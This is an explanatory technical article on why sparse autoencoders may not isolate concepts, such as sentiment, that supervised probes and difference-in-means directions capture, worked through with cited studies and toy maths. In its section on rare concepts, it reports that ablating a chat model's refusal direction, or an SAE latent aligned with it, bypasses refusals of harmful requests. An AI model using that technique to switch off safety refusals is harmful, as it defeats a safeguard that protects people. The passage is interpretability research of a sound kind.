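# Why a sparse autoencoder may not isolate a concept that a supervised direction captures, with sentiment as the test case

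## Sparse autoencoders, supervised directions and what it means to isolate a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It converts one of the model's internal vectors into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the nonzero ones. The training uses no labels. Researchers hope each entry will track something recognisable, such as a famous bridge or a security flaw in code, and many do.

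Someone who already knows which concept they want to find has a simpler option. They can collect texts with and without the concept, label them, and fit a single vector, called a supervised direction, to the difference. This direction can capture a concept that no single SAE entry captures, and it is then unclear whether the SAE failed or the model never had a single representation of the concept. Sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, is a convenient test case because people can label it easily and because Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction for it in several models.

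### The residual stream and its directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector for each one. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back, so each vector is a running sum of the layers' contributions so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is an activation, a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers.

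Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works badly. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most interpretability work therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If $v$ is the unit vector in that direction and $x$ is the network's activation vector, the dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how strongly the concept is present.

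A second hypothesis, superposition, explains how a model could represent so many concepts. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and a network can use these directions to represent concepts if only a few concepts are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed this account. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses both hypotheses to motivate SAEs: if every activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large pool, a method that recovers the pool should recover the concepts.

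### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder, which turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

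The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry $z_i$ is called a latent. Its decoder direction $d_i$ is the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and an active latent adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. The reconstruction error is $e = x - \hat{x}$.

The entries of $z$ are never negative, so a latent can add some amount of its decoder direction or none, but it cannot subtract it.

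Training minimises a loss with two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where the first part is the squared reconstruction error, $S$ grows as the code becomes less sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Neither part refers to any concept. Three designs dominate, and they differ in how they keep the code sparse:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty replaces negative values with zero and charges the loss for the sum of all the entries, which pushes weak ones down to zero.
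- TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and charges a fixed amount for every active latent whatever its size.

The L1 penalty depends on the size of an entry as well as its presence, so it shrinks the entries that remain active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces JumpReLU to address this and illustrates the problem with a toy case. Suppose the encoder's value for a concept is high when the concept is present and slightly above zero when it is absent. Plain ReLU then produces false positives. Lowering the encoder's offset removes them, but it also makes the SAE underestimate the concept when it is present. JumpReLU uses a threshold to separate the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of how active it is.

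Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, roughly 65% of which never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, the average number of latents active on a token (the L0) was below 300, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore left in the reconstruction error, which no latent represents.

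### Three ways to fit a direction with labels

The difference in means is the simplest supervised direction. Average the activations of the positive texts, average those of the negative texts, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x.$$

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the same activations. It is usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a text is positive as $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot x})$. The weight vector $w$, scaled to length one, is the direction. Both methods need each example labeled positive or negative, and neither tests whether the model uses the resulting direction.

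*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which fits a direction for its causal effect. DAS runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source. It rotates both activations into a new set of axes, replaces one or more of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotates back, and lets the model finish its computation. If the replaced coordinates carry sentiment, a favourable base review and a hostile source should produce a hostile output. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match that expectation as often as possible, while the model's weights stay frozen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching, the copying of activations from one run into another,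 in a transformed basis.

DAS needs more supervision than a probe does, because it requires pairs of inputs and, for each pair, the output the model should give after the swap. It can also succeed on a network that hasn't learned the task. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS achieved nothing when the hidden layer was small, but when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, it found random structure it could use to steer the output. A good DAS score on a large activation therefore means little without a baseline from an untrained network.

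The three methods return similar but not identical vectors. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the difference in means and the probe (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). DAS had a similarity of 0.87 with each of them, and a random direction had a similarity of 0.02 or less with all three. Since sentiment has no single supervised direction, it would be unreasonable to demand that an SAE match any of the three more closely than they match each other.

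### Four tests of isolation

A sparse autoencoder isolates a concept if it represents the concept in a single latent that activates when the concept is present, stays inactive otherwise, and changes only that concept when someone alters the latent. A latent can meet some of these four conditions without meeting them all.

1. Detection: the latent fires on most texts that have the concept (high recall) and on few that lack it (high precision).
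2. Direction: the latent's decoder direction has a high cosine similarity with the supervised direction.
3. Steering: changing the latent's value changes the concept in the model's output.
4. Selectivity: the same change leaves other properties of the output alone.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes a similar distinction, using sentiment as an example. A latent may predict sentiment, be useful for steering it, or be what the model itself uses to determine it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

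Recall is a persistent weakness in detection, even though detection looks easy by comparison. To measure precision, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well around a thousand activating passages for each of four latents fitted the latent's proposed description. Passages with strong activations fitted it well, and those with weak activations fitted it less well. The researchers had more difficulty measuring recall, which is how reliably a latent fires on text that fits its description, so a latent with impressive examples may still cover only a small part of its concept.

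To test detection, Gao and colleagues started with 61 labelled classification datasets. For each one, they fitted a one-variable logistic probe to every latent and kept the best score. The probes used each latent's value before TopK set the small values to zero, so a latent's score can reflect information from texts on which that latent is inactive.

An SAE that scores better on the usual measures is not necessarily better at detecting a concept. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. It used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in outer space and "space" between teeth, and checked whether the most active latent changed when the meaning did. ReLU had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK,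 even though JumpReLU and TopK were designed to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Word senses are a much narrower target than sentiment, so the ranking may not hold for sentiment, but better reconstruction probably doesn't guarantee better detection there either.

The direction test is separate from detection because a latent's encoder weights determine when it fires, while its decoder weights determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A latent that fires only on praise for actors could have near-perfect precision for positive sentiment, but its decoder direction would still contain a good deal of information about acting.

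Steering means adding a direction to the activation, $x' = x + \alpha v$, or changing a latent's value from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, which gives

$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i.$$

The second formula keeps the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that feeding only the edited reconstruction forward drops this error, so the measured effect includes both the edit and the damage from losing the error. Directional ablation, by contrast, removes the component along a unit vector, $x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$, or replaces that component with an average value. The experimenter then measures what the model loses.

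Steering along a direction can work even if the model was not using that direction beforehand. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues in which the patched direction combines a component that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output with one that affects the output but is normally dormant. Patching passes a signal from the first component to the second, which changes the answer through a pathway the model had not used. Ablation can also make a direction the model does use appear unused, because a redundant pathway may compensate when the direction is removed.

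Selectivity gets the least attention of the four tests, although it is the closest to the everyday meaning of "isolate". It requires someone to list what should stay fixed, such as the topic or the fluency of the text, and to measure that too. Common scores don't include it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) defines one such score, the mean correlation coefficient, which finds the unit that correlates best with each concept and averages those correlations. The paper rightly treats it as a hypothesis that a perfect score of 1 means each concept can be steered on its own. The correlations measure how units vary with the labels on ordinary text, not how later layers respond when someone forces a unit to a new value.

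### Five senses of "distributed"

People often explain an SAE's failure to isolate a concept by saying that the concept is "distributed". The word has at least five meanings here, and a concept can be distributed in some of these senses without causing a problem for the SAE.

A concept can be distributed across neurons and still be a single direction. Geiger and colleagues show this with a two-neuron network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Turning on the first input adds 0.94 to the first neuron and 0.34 to the second. Turning on the second input adds −0.34 to the first neuron and 0.94 to the second. The network sums the neurons, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. With only the second input on, the result is −1.2, so the answer is "false". Suppose we then replace the first neuron's value with 0.60, its value when both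 inputs are on. If that neuron alone represented the first input, the answer would change to "true", but the result is −0.26 and the answer stays "false". If we instead rotate the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees and replace the first rotated coordinate with its value from the run with both inputs on, the result is 0.08 and the answer becomes "true". The network therefore represents the first input as a single direction, (0.94, 0.34), that involves both neurons.

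The same holds in the residual stream, which has far more coordinates. As Tigges and colleagues expected, the sentiment directions they found were not sparse, because in theory the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. In practice some do, an effect that *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes to Adam, a standard training algorithm. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this rotated sense of "distributed" trivial. It doesn't hinder an SAE, whose decoder directions can point anywhere.

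A more serious problem is that the model may need several directions for what people call one concept. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fitted concept vector can shift with the data and with how the probe is trained, which is a reason to think of a concept as a subspace. A successful probe cannot rule this out. Olah imagines a network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe for "red" would work perfectly by adding up the neurons for red circle, red square and so on, even though the network has no unit for red. An SAE that returned the combinations would describe that network correctly.

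How a concept is distributed across latents, by contrast, is a property of the SAE, because a different dictionary trained on the same activations can divide them differently. Even where the model has one clean direction for a concept, an SAE may divide the concept among more specific latents (feature splitting) or leave a general latent inactive on inputs where a specific latent's decoder direction already includes the general one (feature absorption).

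In the last two senses, a concept can be distributed across layers or across token positions. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that the representation of "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" moved from the negative to the positive side of the sentiment direction as successive layers processed the negation. An SAE trained on one layer has access to only one stage of that process. The same researchers found sentiment at commas and at the neutral word "movie" as well as on emotional words. This complicates even the detection test, because a latent that fires once per review, at a comma, has very high recall if the labels apply to reviews but very low recall if they apply to tokens.

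Suppose we record the residual stream at one layer and one position for each of a few thousand film reviews, half of them favourable and half hostile. Subtracting one half's average from the other's gives a vector that tells the two halves apart and can turn praise into complaint when added to the activations. An SAE trained on the same layer might have one latent for admired performances, another for dull plots and a third for the word "masterpiece", but none that activates on favourable reviews in general and on nothing else. The reconstruction loss, the sparsity penalty, the ban on negative latent values and the choice of training text could each produce this result even if the model does have a single sentiment direction. Or the SAE's split could be accurate, and the vector from the labelled reviews could be a sum of several things that tend to occur together when people like a film.

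## What the reconstruction loss rewards

The loss function is the first possible cause to consider, because it contains no term for sentiment or any other concept. Templeton and colleagues call it "only a proxy" for their goal of finding latents that people can interpret and that explain the model's behaviour. In their experience, SAEs with a low loss tended to have such latents, but they had little confidence that this was the best loss to minimise.

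A concept gets its own latent only if that latent removes enough squared error. Suppose a concept is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, where it adds an amount $s$ to the activation along a unit vector $v$, and suppose no other latent rebuilds that amount. A latent with decoder direction $v$ that fires on exactly those tokens, with the right value, removes $s^2$ from the squared error each time. Averaged over all tokens,

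$$\text{error removed} = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[s^2 \mid \text{concept present}\big].$$

By this formula, a concept that appears on half of all tokens with a strength of 1 has a value of 0.5, while one that appears on one token in a thousand with a strength of 30 has a value of 0.9. A concept's value doubles when its frequency doubles and quadruples when its strength doubles. The formula doesn't include how reliably the direction separates one kind of text from another.

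### Easy to detect, hardly worth rebuilding

A toy example shows how far apart the two criteria can be. Let activations have 1,000 dimensions, with independent normal noise of variance 1 in each. Half the texts are favourable and half are hostile, and the two classes are centred at $+2$ and $-2$ along a single direction $v$. With $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 1000$,

$$\text{share of variance} = \frac{\mu^2}{d\sigma^2 + \mu^2} = \frac{4}{1004} \approx 0.4\%, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%,$$

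where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

The classifier uses only the sign of $v \cdot x$, so noise in the other 999 directions doesn't affect it, and each class centre is two standard deviations from the boundary. The reconstruction error adds up the errors in all 1,000 directions. An SAE that reconstructed everything except the class difference would explain 99.6% of the variance, but its output wouldn't show whether a text was favourable. With 4,000 dimensions, the class difference would account for only 0.1% of the variance, but the classifier would be just as accurate.

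The same contrast holds for noise of any shape. If the classes are centred at $+m$ and $-m$ and share a noise covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\text{share of variance} = \frac{\|m\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \|m\|^2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{m^\top \Sigma^{-1} m}\right).$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total noise over all directions. The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ discounts each direction by its noise, so a small difference is easy to detect in a direction with little noise. In the toy example, raising the noise along $v$ alone to a standard deviation of 4 cuts accuracy to 69%, but the concept's share of the variance barely changes.

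Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured a gap of this kind in images. They trained classifiers on filtered photographs from TinyImagenet. Test accuracy was 45% when they kept the directions that hold the top 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only the bottom directions, which hold 20% of it. Reconstruction and classification agreed well on images without backgrounds, but the mismatch grew with more classes and more realistic scenes. Pixels aren't residual-stream activations, so the figures don't carry over, but the experiment shows that the toy example's arithmetic can matter in real data.

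Real activations differ from the toy model in several ways, and the differences don't all favor the same conclusion. In a language model, the toy's noise is replaced largely by other concepts, many of which an SAE can rebuild with a few latents each. Sentiment also comes in degrees and is absent from many tokens, so it doesn't form two tight clusters. Finally, $v$ has a variance of 5 in the toy and every other direction has a variance of 1, whereas in real activations many directions have more variance than the one a researcher cares about.

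### Why a weak concept goes missing

Under squared error, how the latents represent a weak concept has little effect on the training loss. The toy example does not show that squared error scatters weak concepts across many latents.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance without using labels. No autoencoder of the same size with only linear layers can reconstruct the data better. In the toy example, given enough samples, the first component is $v$, because the data vary most along $v$. PCA therefore finds the concept exactly, even though the class difference accounts for only 0.4% of the variance.

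If 300 of the other directions have their variance raised to 10, the concept's direction drops to 301st place by variance, and the class difference falls to about 0.1% of the total variance. A classifier is still right 97.7% of the time. Suppose an SAE's dictionary consists of these 1,000 directions, and it can keep 64 of them per text (with negative values allowed, for simplicity). It would minimise squared error by keeping the 64 coordinates largest in magnitude. The concept's coordinate would be among them on fewer than 3% of texts. On the rest, the concept would be left in the reconstruction error, and no other latent would represent it.

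*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports the same all-or-nothing behaviour in a small network trained to compress 32 synthetic inputs into 8 dimensions and reconstruct them. Each input was zero 95% of the time. The loss multiplied the squared error on each successive input by a smaller weight. The trained network dropped the 10 inputs with the lowest weights and represented the other 22 well. This network is not an SAE, and the experimenters chose the weights by hand, but a weight on squared error works much as a concept's squared strength does in an SAE's loss.

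Sentiment can still end up scattered across latents as a side effect. In the film-review example, the latents for admired performances and for the word "masterpiece" may each remove plenty of error on its own. If their decoder directions overlap a little with $v$, the reconstructions of favourable and hostile reviews will differ along $v$ by the sum of many small contributions. Someone who then looks for sentiment in the dictionary will find it spread across latents that were learned separately, not split from a single sentiment latent.

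The choice of data can change which directions PCA finds first. Using sentences that are identical except for one adjective removes most of the variation that would otherwise dominate, and PCA may then find the concept first, as it did for Tigges and colleagues with sentiment. But choosing such sentences requires knowing the concept in advance, so the data selection adds a good deal of supervision.

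### When one direction holds most of the variance

Many language models contain a direction with far more variance than any in the toy example. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, concentrated on particular tokens, often the first. Early layers produce them, and later layers direct surplus attention to those tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured their effect in ten models and found that the first principal component (PC1) alone held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

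This makes explained variance a poor guide to what an SAE has learned. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits into

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the factor $1 - w_1$ shrinks the second. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. On tokens with massive activations, SAEs for three of the models also used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions that overlapped with PC1.

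If this crowding keeps concepts from getting their own latents, removing PC1 should help. Delisle and Tan subtracted it before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The error outside PC1 fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%. They then fitted probes to the latents on four labelled datasets. Two cover sentiment, in sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and in Amazon product reviews, and the other two cover news topics and emotions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models. The columns without a dataset name average all four tasks and use the standard SAEs.

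| Model | SST-2, 20 latents: standard SAE | SST-2, 20 latents: PC1 removed | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 85.7 | 85.4 | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.7 | 88.2 | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.8 | 90.1 | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.2 | 90.0 | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

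Removing PC1 made almost no difference to detection. With 20 latents, the four-task average changed by less than one percentage point in every model, and with one latent it rose in some models and fell in others. PC1 also carries little information about the labels. A probe on the full activation did as well without PC1 as with it, and a probe on PC1 alone scored 38–40%, compared with roughly 35% for guessing. Massive activations inflate the usual measure of an SAE's quality, but they don't explain why reading sentiment from the code takes many latents.

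The large gain from using twenty latents instead of one is consistent with the idea that these concepts lack a latent of their own. The averages exaggerate the gain, though, because two of the tasks have more than two classes, and one latent's value can't separate articles into four topics very well.

The problem is also smaller in many public SAEs. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the unexplained fraction outside PC1 was typically only 2–5% higher than the reported fraction. This is partly due to preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs, for example, rescale every token's activation to the same length before encoding it.

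Whitening goes further than removing one direction. It rotates activations onto their principal components and rescales each component to a variance of 1, which would give the concept in the second toy the same variance as the 300 stronger directions. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening. They scored each SAE on 35 two-way classification tasks, using a probe that could read only one latent. The SAEs trained with whitening reconstructed activations less well but were better at capturing a concept in a single latent. Accuracy rose from about 76% to 81% for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, while explained variance fell by about 5%.

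The result is consistent with the variance argument but isn't a clean test of it. Sarawatula and Klindt undid the whitening before they computed the reconstruction error, so high-variance directions still counted for more in the loss. Whitening also changed the encoder's input and the space in which the sparsity penalty applied, and these changes may explain the gain. The gain was mostly in detection. On two tests of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept, ReLU SAEs improved a great deal, but TopK SAEs showed no significant change.

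### Rare concepts and the choice of training text

The other factor in the formula is $p$, the concept's frequency in the training text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of frequency using the concept of refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues had already found a supervised direction for refusal by taking the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating this direction makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

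Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, using the same settings, with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens each. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The researchers then tried to rebuild the refusal direction as a weighted sum of a few decoder directions from each SAE. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to rebuild it more accurately than the chat SAE did with one.

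The leading latents in the two SAEs respond to different text. In the chat SAE, the strongest one fired at the end of harmful requests, on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. In the web-text SAE, the latent best aligned with refusal fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to track talk of harm in general. Another web-text latent, among those that contributed most to the direction, fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text SAE has no refusal latent, but latents for other things together approximate the refusal direction.

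Kissane and colleagues also ablated the best-aligned latent's decoder direction at every layer and token while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the chat latent's direction bypassed refusals more often than ablating the web-text latent's, and slightly more often than ablating the supervised direction. They measured only how often the model complied and checked a sample of answers for signs of general damage, so they did not test whether the ablation affects only refusal.

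Standard scores would hardly have shown the difference. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the web-text SAE 75%. The model's chat training doesn't account for the difference, since an SAE trained on chat text with the base model, which had no chat training, rebuilt the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on web text with the chat model.

The paper's explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in web text while general talk of harm is common, so a latent for the former would be wasted, as the formula predicts for a small $p$. The experiments used one small model and only one SAE per dataset, all with the older ReLU design, so the size of the effect could easily differ elsewhere. The explanation also applies less readily to sentiment, because approval and complaint are both common in web text. If an SAE trained on web text has no general sentiment latent,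 rarity is probably not the main reason, although it could still explain why a narrower latent is missing, such as one for the overall verdict of a film review.

### What ends up in the reconstruction error

A concept that no latent rebuilds, directly or by the side route, must be in the reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined that error for published SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The best linear map from the activation $x$ to the error $e$ predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, so the error is not just noise. Shrinkage, where reconstructions point the right way but are slightly too short, could explain some of this predictability. It doesn't explain most of it, because the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, and pure shrinkage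 would give nearly 1. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

The concept dropped in the toy example would appear as linearly predictable error, because the missing piece, $(v \cdot x)\,v$, is a linear function of the activation. Real SAE error also has a part that no linear map predicts. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the one trained on the linear part reconstructed its target better, and its latents were about five percentage points more interpretable. In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as SAEs grew wider at the same L0, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. A wider SAE may therefore recover concepts that a narrow one left out, but width alone seems unlikely to remove the nonlinear error. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

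None of these tests used a labelled concept, so they don't show whether the reconstruction loses sentiment. Delisle and Tan's probing results suggest that it loses little. On their four tasks, a probe on 100 latents came within one to four percentage points of a probe on the full activation, so little label information is left for the error to hold. But a probe can recover a label from latents that only correlate with it, so the sentiment direction itself could still be partly in the error. For detection, at least, most of the information is in the code, but it is spread across multiple latents.

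### Concepts that never come apart

Some concepts would defeat an SAE even with unlimited latents and perfect reconstruction. Suppose a model represents favourable tone along $u$ and a recommendation to see the film along $w$, and that in the training text both are always present together with equal strength $s$. Every activation then contains $s(u + w)$, and neither vector ever appears alone. Any other pair of vectors with the same sum would produce exactly the same activations:

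$$s(u + w) = s\big((u + r) + (w - r)\big) \quad \text{for every vector } r.$$

Reconstruction error can't distinguish these pairs, because the data are identical under all of them. Labels for the same texts wouldn't help either, since the labels for tone and recommendation would match on every text. Separating tone from recommendation requires texts where the two differ, an intervention on the model, or an assumption about which decomposition is preferable.

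A few exceptions make it possible in principle to separate two concepts, but doing so barely reduces the reconstruction loss. Let $u$ and $w$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the two concepts, and let 1% of the relevant texts be favourable without recommending the film. One merged latent in the direction $u + w$ rebuilds the other 99% perfectly, but on the exceptions it can rebuild only half of the squared length $s^2$. The average error is therefore $0.005\,s^2$ out of a total of $1.99\,s^2$, or about 0.25%. In return, the merged code needs one fewer latent in the dictionary and one fewer active latent on 99% of the texts. A researcher with labels has an advantage here because she can collect a few hundred exceptions and give them as much weight as everything else, whereas an SAE's loss weights them by how often they occur.

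The difficulty also arises in trained models. Balestriero and LeCun trained image autoencoders that reached the same reconstruction error but supported classification accuracies from 50% to almost 90%. In language models, PC1 is a particularly clear example. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this single direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel each other in other directions, and the reconstruction error is the same. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point and compared the latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the top 50 latents in one SAE had no counterpart in another, because each SAE had reconstructed PC1 from a different set of latents.

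They then added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2. Partly aligned latents need larger values to rebuild the same signal, so the penalty favours latents that point along PC1. The share of the top 50 with a counterpart rose from 6% to 95%, while the reconstruction error outside PC1 and the number of active latents each changed by less than 1%. The activations were compatible with both kinds of dictionary, and the penalty determined which one the SAE learned.

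## How the sparsity penalty divides a general concept among specific latents

The L1 penalty that Delisle and Tan added pushed the SAE towards the dictionary a researcher would want. The same penalty does harm when a general concept occurs together with more specific ones, because it then favours feature absorption, in which specific latents keep the general one from firing. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect and traced it to the sparsity penalty. Absorption can happen even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly and has a latent available for every concept.

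### Why one merged latent is cheaper than two

Let $p$ be a unit vector for a general concept, such as positive sentiment. Let $c$ be a perpendicular unit vector for a specific concept that occurs only with it, such as the word "masterpiece" used as praise. Some texts have the activation $p$ and others have $p + c$. An SAE with two latents can rebuild both kinds perfectly in two ways. The first way gives each vector its own latent, so texts with both concepts need two active latents:

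$$p + c = 1 \cdot p + 1 \cdot c, \qquad L_0 = 2, \quad L_1 = 2.$$

The second way keeps one latent for $p$ and points the other along $p + c$. SAEs with an L1 penalty usually keep decoder directions at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions. The merged direction is therefore $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, and

$$p + c = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad L_0 = 1, \quad L_1 = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

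The second code gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent, which is an advantage in all three dominant designs. It lowers an L1 penalty by $0.59\lambda$ on each such text. In a JumpReLU SAE it avoids the fixed penalty for one active latent, and in a TopK SAE it frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. The advantage depends on the general latent staying inactive whenever $c$ is present, because otherwise the reconstruction would include $p$ twice.

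Training can reach this solution in small steps. Suppose the general latent's encoder reads $p - \delta c$ and the specific latent's decoder direction is $c + \delta p$, scaled to length one, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On a text with both concepts the general latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the specific one has the value $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, while

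$$L_1(\delta) = 1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Every small increase in $\delta$ lowers the loss, so gradient descent has no barrier to cross. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result without rescaling the decoder directions, in which case the total falls from 2 to 1.

They also trained SAEs on synthetic data with four perpendicular concepts and four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, each latent matched one concept exactly. When the second concept occurred only alongside the first, the first latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the second latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the two concepts' directions. The other two latents still matched their concepts. A similar test with twelve concepts and a batch version of TopK, which has no L1 penalty, gave the same pattern.

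Sentiment is unlikely to meet the strict condition that the specific concept never occurs without the general one. A critic who calls a film "a masterpiece of tedium", for example, uses the word "masterpiece" without positive sentiment. In one variant of the synthetic test, the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent still fired when both concepts were present, but with a value of 0.67 instead of 1. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

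It also appeared under a strict hierarchy when the general concept varied in strength. With the specific concept present, the general latent had a value of 0.22 when its concept had strength 1, 0.12 at strength 0.9, and zero at strength 0.75. These values imply that the specific latent supplies a fixed 0.78 of the general direction and the general latent supplies only any remainder. Such weak values could easily fall below a threshold on the general latent, so the general concept would be missed.

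### What absorption would do to a sentiment latent

Suppose ten specific contexts, such as praise for an actor or delight at an ending, each cover 8% of positive texts without overlapping, and each has its own merged latent. Together they cover 80% of positive texts, so the general latent fires on only the remaining 20%. If the general latent instead stayed active on every positive text, the code would average 1.8 active latents per text and an L1 of 1.8. With the merged latents, these averages fall to 1 and 1.33. A probe along $p$ still detects every case, because $p \cdot x = 1$ on every positive text, whichever latents are active. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that information can be present even when a latent is inactive.

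This general latent has perfect precision, and its decoder direction is exactly $p$, so adding that direction steers the model just as the supervised direction would. But its recall is only 20%, and setting it to zero changes nothing on the other 80% of positive texts. To remove sentiment from those texts, a researcher would have to switch off the merged latents, which would also remove information about the actor or the ending.

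If half the texts are positive, a classifier that uses only the general latent is right 60% of the time. Each merged latent adds four percentage points, so accuracy reaches 100% with eleven latents. The one-latent averages in Delisle and Tan's experiments are close to 60%, though the match may be a coincidence.

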